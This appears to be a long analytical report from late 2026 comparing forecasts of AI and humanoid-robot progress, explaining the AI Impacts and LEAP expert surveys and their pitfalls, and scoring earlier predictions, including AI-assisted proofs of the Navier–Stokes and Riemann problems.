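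At least one item on the list is doubtful. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs and claims they are 99% reliable at human speed. If the claim is true, at least some humanoids do practical work, though it is very narrow.

Brooks has scored his own predictions every January since 2018, which few forecasters do. He judges that they have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. In two of them, he predicted that before 2028 no robot would physically assist the elderly with several tasks or carry a parcel from a van into a house. In mid-2026 he declared both correct ahead of time, because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either. But most of his forecasts take the form "no earlier than", so they can fail only if the technology arrives early, not if it arrives decades late. His record shows that he is good at recognising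 hype, but it is weaker evidence of how well he would forecast in a period of unusually fast progress. He admits that he did not foresee large language models or the growth of SpaceX's launches.

He currently predicts that the usable dexterity of humanoid robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He allows that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so two judges could easily disagree about whether the prediction came true.

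People who expect a faster change argue that robotics will soon benefit from progress in general AI. Foundation for American Innovation's *How frontier AI models could leapfrog robotics progress* concedes that new language models have done little for robots so far, because earlier ones were already good enough at reading commands and recognising objects, and movement was the hard part. But it argues that a sufficiently capable general model might control robots itself or greatly improve how developers train them. *Robot-Use Agents* adds that such a model could then use every internet-connected robot as a tool. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects a robot that can assemble copies of itself in less than two years.

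This argument is a good reply to Brooks on research time. Astra had no training for particular robots, yet it beat models whose makers had spent years on such training. If the next few models improve as much, a skill that he expects in the 2040s could appear in a laboratory this decade. The argument does not address deployment, however. A more capable model cannot make a motor run cooler or put up a reducer factory overnight, though it could help the engineers who work on both. Reaching a billion humanoids in ten years, from perhaps 100,000 today, would require 2.5-fold growth every year. SpaceX's total of Falcon 9 launches, which Brooks considers a phenomenal case of scaling, grew by 38% a year over eight years.

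### Forecasts from people with less to sell

Investors' analysts and independent roboticists mostly place large numbers of humanoids in the 2030s or later.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Reger | Robots take every physical task | August 2028 to August 2031 |
| Musk | 100 million humanoids worldwide | May 2031 |
| Morgan Stanley | China makes about 450,000 humanoids a year | 2030 |
| Experts cited by The Economist | The first million humanoids in US homes | About 2031 to 2041 |
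| Holson | Home robots | 2032 at the earliest |
| Musk | More than a billion humanoids | September 2036 |
| Brooks | Robot hands still far worse than human ones | Beyond 2036 |
| Morgan Stanley | More than a billion humanoids | 2050, with slow adoption until the mid-2030s |

Morgan Stanley and Musk agree on the eventual number of humanoids but differ by about fourteen years on when it will be reached. The Economist thinks a commercial market for humanoids is unlikely this decade, which is consistent with the earliest date forecast for a million of them in American homes. Only Reger and Musk expect robots to transform physical work within about five years, and both would profit if customers and investors believed it.

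The gap between software and robots also affects how to read general AI forecasts. AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes manual work. Someone who expects AI to automate its own research in 2027 but agrees with Brooks about robot hands could therefore expect AGI in 2028 but would have to put HLMI after 2036.

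## What surveys of experts say about timelines

The AI Impacts surveys are the best-known evidence of when AI researchers as a group expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the latest round, from December 2024, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. AI Futures now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, 15 years earlier, but the two forecasts concern different events, and the survey is almost two years older. A second survey series, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), forecasts AGI in the 2050s, even though its definition of AGI doesn't require physical work.

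### Who answers the AI Impacts survey

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four rounds of a survey of AI researchers since 2016. Her team writes to every author it can reach who recently published in leading AI conferences or journals, so it doesn't choose people for their fame or opinions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went to authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the later rounds added four more outlets. The questions have stayed almost the same.

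The table gives the year in which the researchers' combined forecast reaches 50%. Full automation of labour means that machines could take over every occupation.

| When | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the last round in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes how it was done. The team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. In 2016, 352 researchers had put HLMI at 2061, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. (Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 round. The 2060 in the table follows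 from the researchers' own statement that the 2023 date was 13 years earlier.)

These dates come from a curve fitted to the responses, not from the median answer. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and then combine the curves into one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement. The choice of method can affect the result. In the 2016 round, the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 100 years, according to a table in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), but the paper's headline figure was about 120 years.

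### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

The HLMI question covers every task, while full automation of labour means that, for every occupation, somebody could build a machine that does it better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines both in terms of what is feasible, not what employers will adopt. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, full automation should come no later than HLMI, but the 2023 respondents put it 69 years later.

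AI Impacts doesn't know why. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that round, points out that the questions come in different settings. Before asking about full automation, the survey asks about particular occupations, including AI researcher. Respondents who have just imagined AI doing their own job may set a harder test than those who picture a list of tasks. The word "occupation" may also make respondents think of responsibility and trust, although the survey tells them to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human.

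The HLMI question also includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the full-automation question does not. This probably explains only a small part of the gap. The combined forecast for full automation reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. A straight line between those points gives about 15% in 2047, when the HLMI forecast reaches 50%. For disruption alone to explain the difference, wars or other disasters would have to prevent seven in ten of the cases in which HLMI would otherwise have arrived by 2047.

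Most of the gap between the answers to the two questions is probably a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is worded. The questions are unlikely to have reached different kinds of people by chance, because AI Impacts assigns them at random and the gap ran in the same direction in 2022 (104 years) and 2024 (56 years).

A newspaper can therefore accurately report either 2047 or 2116 as the survey's 50% date. A reader with no reason to prefer one wording could average the two forecasts, which puts the chance of human-level machines by 2047 at about a third instead of a half. The wording matters less for early arrival, since the forecasts reach 10% only ten years apart, in 2027 and 2037. Those dates are more useful than the 50% dates for deciding whether to prepare for early arrival.

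Changes between rounds are also more reliable than the dates, because the wording of each question stayed the same. From 2022 to 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. From 2023 to 2024, they moved by five and 18 years. The first change may be partly due to the wider set of conferences, but the 2023 and 2024 rounds drew on the same six outlets.

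### LEAP's forecast for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a monthly survey called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the survey's first report, describes a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists, with a sample of the public for comparison. The institute also surveys superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

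For the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panelists gave the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they would expect that agreement if it happens.

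In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median arrival year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

A report that quotes only 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. To include it, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

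| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% halfway between the 40% for 2050 and the 60% for 2065, so around 2057.

This calculation treats the group as one person, although the 80% and the 2050 may come from different panelists. In a hypothetical panel of three, Ana is certain that AGI will come before 2100 and thinks it 90% likely to come by 2050. Ben gives it an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it comes, a 30% chance of coming by 2050. Carla's two figures are 40% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the panelists' own probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 90%, 24% and 20%, which have a median of only 24% and a mean of 45%. The institute could find the true median by multiplying each panelist's figures separately. Without the individual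 answers, 2057 is a rough estimate that could be several years off in either direction.

The date is also for agreement among the panelists, which might come some years after AGI itself.

By definition, LEAP's AGI should come before HLMI, because it need not do physical work and may cost five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI must do every task more cheaply than people. Yet the panel's date is later than the AI Impacts date, by eight years if one uses 2050 for the panel and by 15 if one uses 2057, even though the panel answered 16 months after the AI Impacts respondents. The wait for agreement may explain some of this gap. The rest probably comes from differences in who was surveyed and how the questions were worded. It would therefore be a mistake to put dates from the two surveys on one timeline and read them as a sequence of events.

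Panelists in the same wave also forecast how much AI will matter by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance.

They thus see a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture by 2040, though the answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Many panelists may think that AI can transform society without meeting the strict definition of AGI, or a few with very high expectations may be raising the average. Among people who had also answered the first wave nine months earlier, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

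### The error in LEAP's first report

In November 2025, the institute reported in *Introducing LEAP* that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, shortens years of research to days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted the panel's views with a forecast Amodei made at Davos that January. He had said AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027.

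Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, quoted the institute's question, which asks what percentage of LEAP panelists will choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the progress made by then. The answer is a share of panelists, not the probability of rapid progress. titotal, a blogger who took up the criticism, showed that this share can differ from the forecaster's own probability even if the forecaster reasons perfectly.

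Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't, because the scenarios are long and people will disagree about which fits best. She should then expect 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 22.5% of the panel to choose "rapid", more than double the chance she gives it. Another panelist who gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 4% if it doesn't, would answer 23%. The published average could come from either belief.

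The institute accepted the criticism and changed the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. It defended its question by arguing that the forecasts can be scored against the panel's votes in 2030, even if people still disagree about how rapid progress was. It also said the question has no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which has several pieces of evidence.

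The new sentence matches the question, but it cannot show what respondents had in mind. The question is three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster has admitted misreading it. If the institute's own staff confused a share with a probability, some panelists very likely did too. titotal proposes asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding a separate question that can be scored.

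Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario has AI doing standard household and factory tasks by 2030, including loading a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expect less have no option to choose, and the range of options may push other people's answers upwards. The correction does not address this problem.

The 2026 AGI question also depends on what the panel will say, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree that AGI has arrived. If panelists trust their colleagues to recognise AGI, that probability should be close to the one they would give for its arrival.

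### Matching warnings to survey questions

Company heads and forecasters give dates decades earlier than some of these surveys. Part of the gap comes from differences in definitions and conditions and from the age of the surveys, so not all of it reflects disagreement.

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI could arrive in two to three years. His estimate had been five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030, or possibly sooner, in May 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The survey question closest to his forecast is LEAP's. No survey question closely matches AI Futures' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the table compares it with HLMI. The table's entries are rough estimates.

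| | Hassabis and LEAP | AI Futures and AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2028–29 and about 2057 | 2027 and 2042 |
| Gap | 28 years | 15 years |
| Due to conditions | 7 years | Close to none |
| Due to the survey's age | 1–2 years | Perhaps 8 years |
| Left for definitions and real disagreement | About 20 years | About 7 years |

Hassabis gives a date for AGI without estimating the chance that it never arrives, so his date should be compared with LEAP's conditional date of 2050 rather than 2057, which narrows the gap between them by seven years. The panel answered five months before he spoke, and he shortened his own estimate by a year or two over that period. If the panelists shortened theirs by as much, the gap would narrow by another year or two.

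A newer survey suggests the definition may account for much of the remaining 20 years. In the first nine days of October, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. That makes 46.6% by October 2028 and 66% by October 2031, so the median falls soon after 2028, close to Hassabis's estimate for AGI.

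The sample is small, and people who answer a technology publication's survey may not be typical. Hassabis also seems to have a higher standard for AGI than Cybernews, because he thinks it still requires continuous learning, better memory and more consistent reasoning. He and the 22.3% who think AGI is already here must define it differently. By his standard, the Cybernews respondents would probably give later dates, so some disagreement would remain. Just over half of them think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, the timing of which can't be planned.

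The survey's age accounts for the largest identifiable part of the gap between its results and the AI Futures forecast. The HLMI date moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two rounds. If it had kept moving at that rate for the 23 months until AI Futures published its forecast, it would now be 2034. That is a long extrapolation from a single change, but events since December 2024 make some movement likely. The forecasters have also changed their dates. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%, according to Lifland and colleagues.

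The conditions attached to the two forecasts differ little. AI Futures assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and AI Impacts asks people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The definitions differ much more, because HLMI includes manual work. A researcher who shares Brooks's doubts about robot hands could easily put seven years or more between the two milestones, so the survey does not show that most researchers reject the 2027 forecast. In the 2023 round, the combined forecast for HLMI, the harder milestone, was a 10% chance by 2027.

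Real disagreement is easier to see among people who discuss the same milestone at the same time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the METR report and the AI Futures update, which he read within days of their publication and takes very seriously. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, while AI Futures puts it above 50%. Both use the same definitions, conditions and dates, so they differ in judgement. The gap may be 10 or 20 percentage points, far less than a comparison of 2027 with 2042 suggests.

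Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a reasonable chance, within six months, of a disaster that kills very large numbers of people or an overthrow of the government. The magazine calls that timing an outlier and reports that even people who fear a takeover mostly expect such extreme risks in a few years. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg column, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the nearest survey question in late spring 2026, about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Christiano's claim is broader, because it includes an overthrow of the government and sets no minimum death toll.

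Experts can also give similar numbers and still disagree, because they may be estimating different things. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that he would not call 10% an unreasonable guess at the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The median answer in the latest AI Impacts round was also 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. But AI Impacts asked about extinction *or* a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the general version of its question sets no deadline.

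Comparing Hinton's figure with the respondents' estimates requires a guess about when they think the danger would come. Suppose a respondent gives the outcome a 10% chance in total, expects it to follow soon after HLMI or not at all, and sees a 40% chance of HLMI by 2036. That implies a 4% risk over the coming decade. If the respondent instead spreads the 10% evenly over a century, the risk for the decade is about 1%. Under these assumptions, Hinton's figure is between 2.5 and 10 times the typical researcher's, and the gap is larger if only extinction is counted.

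Researchers disagreed widely about the risk. Kauk (2026) calculated in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that, among the 1,321 researchers who answered the general version of the question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. He put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. He thinks the models partly repeat published surveys. A person who asks a chatbot about the risk may therefore wrongly conclude that researchers agree.

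### Who answers, and what they know about the future

Most researchers AI Impacts invites do not reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that this probably has little effect on the results about risk. The invitation does not mention risk, the team pays respondents, and about 95% of people who started the 2023 survey finished it. Among researchers who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines, the median probability given for extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

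Known differences in response rates could bias the dates in either direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher and expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner, so a balanced sample might give a slightly earlier date.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023. He objects to the questions instead, arguing in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking for a probability of extinction itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Grace's comparison of informed and uninformed respondents doesn't address this objection, because both groups saw the same question. But the objection applies much less to a question about when machines will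 be able to do every task.

The survey probably also includes too few people from the leading laboratories, which have been publishing less at the six outlets. Laboratory staff are the most likely to expect rapid progress, but adding more of them would change the combined forecast only a little. If AI Impacts enlarged its sample by a tenth with laboratory staff who were all certain that HLMI would arrive before 2042, the combined probability for 2042 would rise from 50% to 54.5%. If laboratory staff know something that other researchers don't, that knowledge will have little effect on the result of a survey that weights everyone equally.

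Public warnings have the opposite problem, since people who expect nothing unusual rarely issue one. The non-profit Palisade Research has filmed interviews with 22 current and former staff of leading laboratories and published 12 of them. As SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports, Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and safety teams are overrepresented. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half. If only 2% of the 20,000 researchers on AI Impacts' list held such views, that would be 400 people, enough for a new warning in the press every day for a year.

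The 2023 paper cautions that its respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Their answers support this caution, because people with a well-worked-out view of the future would not put full automation 69 years after HLMI. Only about a tenth said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. A researcher who spends years making image recognition more accurate may never have had to estimate when a machine could run a hospital.

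People at the leading laboratories see new models months before anyone else, which should help them most with forecasts for the next year. It helps less with forecasts for the 2030s, which also depend on money, chips, laws and ideas that nobody has had yet. Superforecasters are more aware of how often confident predictions fail, but most of them see only what the public sees.

Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same answer to LEAP's AGI question, 2050 and 2047 respectively. This is some evidence against the claim that AI experts exaggerate the importance of their field. It is weaker evidence that the date is right, because both groups read the same news and could share the same mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that both groups had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

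Grace argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whichever official makes the decision. She does not claim that her respondents' dates are reliable. An official who uses the survey this way should consider the whole range of answers. A plan that works only if HLMI arrives in 2042 would ignore the 10% chance that the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave to its arrival by 2027, and the much later dates that their colleagues gave when AI Impacts asked about occupations.

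## How earlier warnings and expert forecasts turned out

By early December 2026, the target dates of several predictions had passed. People who forecast fast change had often predicted AI's effects in workplaces too early, while the expert panels had predicted its abilities on tests and in mathematics too late. Almost every case also involves a dispute about what the prediction's wording meant.

### Predictions of fast change

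Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known failed prediction in the field. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The five-year deadline passed in 2021 and the ten-year deadline in November 2026. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and American training programmes offered a record number of radiology places in 2025.

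Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images. That narrower prediction was partly right, since in 2020 a Google system beat six radiologists at finding breast cancer in mammograms. But radiologists also choose scans, advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and no system had taken over the whole job. Even if he meant only reading images, his advice to stop training radiologists was wrong, because a country that followed it in 2016 would now be short of them.

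Dario Amodei's prediction about code had a much shorter deadline. On 10 March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and essentially all of it within twelve months. He did not say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said the 90% figure was already true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. It was plainly false across the software industry at that time. The prediction for March 2026 failed even at Anthropic, which in June 2026 still described AI's share of its merged code as a large majority.

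The 90% figure also depends on which code one counts. Suppose a company's programmers merge 100,000 lines of code into its products, of which AI wrote 60,000, and also use 400,000 lines of throwaway scripts, of which AI wrote 390,000. AI wrote 60% of the code that customers run and 90% of all the code. Amodei could have prevented this ambiguity by specifying which companies to include and how to count their code.

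David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, told the Guardian in January 2026 that AI would be able to automate a full day of research and development work by late 2026. At a 50% success rate on METR's software tasks, his forecast came true within weeks, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. It is less certain whether the forecast has come true at an 80% success rate. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio applies to the best models of late 2026, whose 50% horizon Benjamin Todd estimates at 30 to 40 hours, they can now complete tasks of 7.5 to 10 hours, roughly a working day, at an 80% success rate.

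Records of real work support Dalrymple's prediction less well. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed a human to step in, and Naam estimates the 80% horizon there at 16 minutes. "Automate" normally means nobody has to step in. The prediction therefore probably came true for well-specified software tasks, but not for a typical day of research at OpenAI.

In February 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They concluded that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a score predicted to rise from 20 to 60 would have risen to 46. The scenario predicted that AI would match the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the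 predicted pace, that would take 35 months, until March 2028.

By November the same group had nearly reversed this verdict. It estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which put real progress five months ahead of the scenario. Both grades can be right, because they measure different things. The February grade relied mostly on public benchmarks and company figures, and the November one on the group's own estimate, derived from an uncertain figure in METR's report. People who grade their own predictions may also be generous with the qualitative ones, which leave more room for judgement.

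*AI 2027* presented an intelligence explosion in 2027 as one plausible course of events. Its authors' median dates at publication were 2028 or later, though critics sometimes treat the scenario as a forecast for 2027. If that year ends without an explosion, it will count against the November forecast, in which the same authors said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

### Benchmarks that outran the panel

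The LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters, by contrast, underestimated progress. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

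The benchmark is small, however, so the miss looks more precise than it is. A commenter on the institute's post noted that the relevant set had 15 problems. A score of 33% is therefore five problems, and the panel's forecast of 14% is about two. When the panel made its forecasts, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number of problems solved by at least one model by two.

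Taking the best score of many models also biases the result upward. If five models each had an independent 20% chance of solving each of the 15 problems, the chance that at least one model would solve five or more is about 59%. A top score of 33% is therefore compatible with a true ability of 20%. Even 20% would be above the panel's forecast for 2026, so the forecast was too low, but perhaps by one year's progress rather than five.

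Forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. In a September 2025 paper about an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters outside the panel had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

LEAP's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 is harder to score because METR's tasks are too easy for newer models. The best published value is still about four hours, for Mythos Preview. That is enough to show that a forecast of two hours was too low, but a forecast of ten hours may be nearly right and would still look far too high if the judges used the last published number.

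Unlike the questions above, one LEAP question concerns how fast people adopt AI. Experts forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide in 2027, and their median forecast is 7.3%. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps to run LEAP, expects 2.2%. He explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he started from a share of 0.27% at the end of 2024 and assumed it would double every year. If his forecast proves closer, the same experts who underestimated progress on benchmarks will have overestimated deployment.

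### The Millennium Prize question

The most important test of the panel so far comes from mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for solving each. It has awarded only one prize, for the Poincaré conjecture. In 2025 LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the others. The median answer for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. The experts' median for 2040 was about 60%.

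Mayland gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis's remark in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half away from solving such a problem, and he had to decide whether this was hype. The remark pointed to the middle of 2026. OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, had the AI system that produced an apparent solution that September, about two months late.

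That solution concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Clay asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly will always continue to, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a blowup can occur. About 10,000 AI agents, working in groups and running on an unreleased model, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

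In OpenAI's result, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. Clay's official wording allows such a force in a proof that flows can break down, so the result answers Clay's question but leaves open whether a fluid can blow up on its own. Scientific American calls forcing an "often-ignored piece" of the problem in its account of the complaints by Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who was working on the problem at the same time. On 20 November, he and Levent Alpöge posted a paper claiming a blowup without any force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they did not release a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, so nobody else could fully verify the claim.

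Mathematicians mostly believe OpenAI's proof but have had much more trouble learning from it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave them confidence in the proof, subject to further scrutiny. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but according to MathWorld, the institute still lists it as active.

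### How far the Riemann proof has been checked

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the zeta function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points on one vertical line in the complex plane. The positions of these zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from a simple estimate. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude as 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, without a conventional paper.

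Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement typed at the top of a file. It cannot confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, and a dishonest or careless author might slip in an extra assumption. A fault in Lean itself could also let a false proof through. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, describes how volunteers dealt with each of these possibilities:

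- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement.
- Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines, without errors, and all got the same exported proof.
- Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with their own mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false argument.
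- The checkers ran on a plain export of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, separately confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof could now be wrong only if several independent programs shared an error or the experts misread a definition that number theorists had studied for years, and both are very unlikely. The certification appeared a day before Alexandr Wang's post on superintelligence, so newspapers that still called the proof unverified afterwards were out of date.

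The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct. The association posted the statement a few hours before the certification, and the certification answers most of the second objection. The first still stands, since Alpöge admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out.

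### Whether either result meets LEAP's criterion

In LEAP's question, AI counts as having substantially assisted if five mathematicians who specialise in the field would agree that its contribution is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". The problem must also be solved, which Mayland takes to mean that Clay has declared it solved. Clay requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians.

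The Riemann proof would probably pass the test of assistance. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting and found a way to adapt it. He credits Claude with the crucial later steps and writes that near the end it "far outpaced me", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Specialists would still have to understand Claude's steps before they could call them original. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also mentions a rival proof by humans, announced the same day. If correct, that proof would show that the problem could be solved without AI.

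The Navier–Stokes result raises the opposite difficulty. AI agents wrote the whole proof, although OpenAI's staff chose the problem, moved agents between approaches and passed on the most useful ideas. But Martin Hairer, a leading expert, told NPR that everyone had expected this problem to be the next to be solved. The criterion sets no time limit for the comparison, so if people would have solved the problem without AI in ten years, specialists could disagree about whether the AI deserves the credit.

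Neither result meets the other half of the criterion yet, and neither can before late 2028 unless the Clay Mathematics Institute changes its rules. The institute has sole authority to modify or interpret them, under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018). Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided about the prize, as The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the institute called Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". It expects rigorous human understanding to be arduous to reach, and it defends the unhurried pace of its evaluations.

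To meet LEAP's 2030 deadline, a paper would have to appear by the end of 2028, and Clay would then have to act almost at once. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and Clay announced the prize in 2010. The same delay after November 2026 would last until 2033 or 2034. The answer is therefore very likely to be yes for 2040 but could easily be no for 2030, even though AI had apparently solved two of the problems by 2026.

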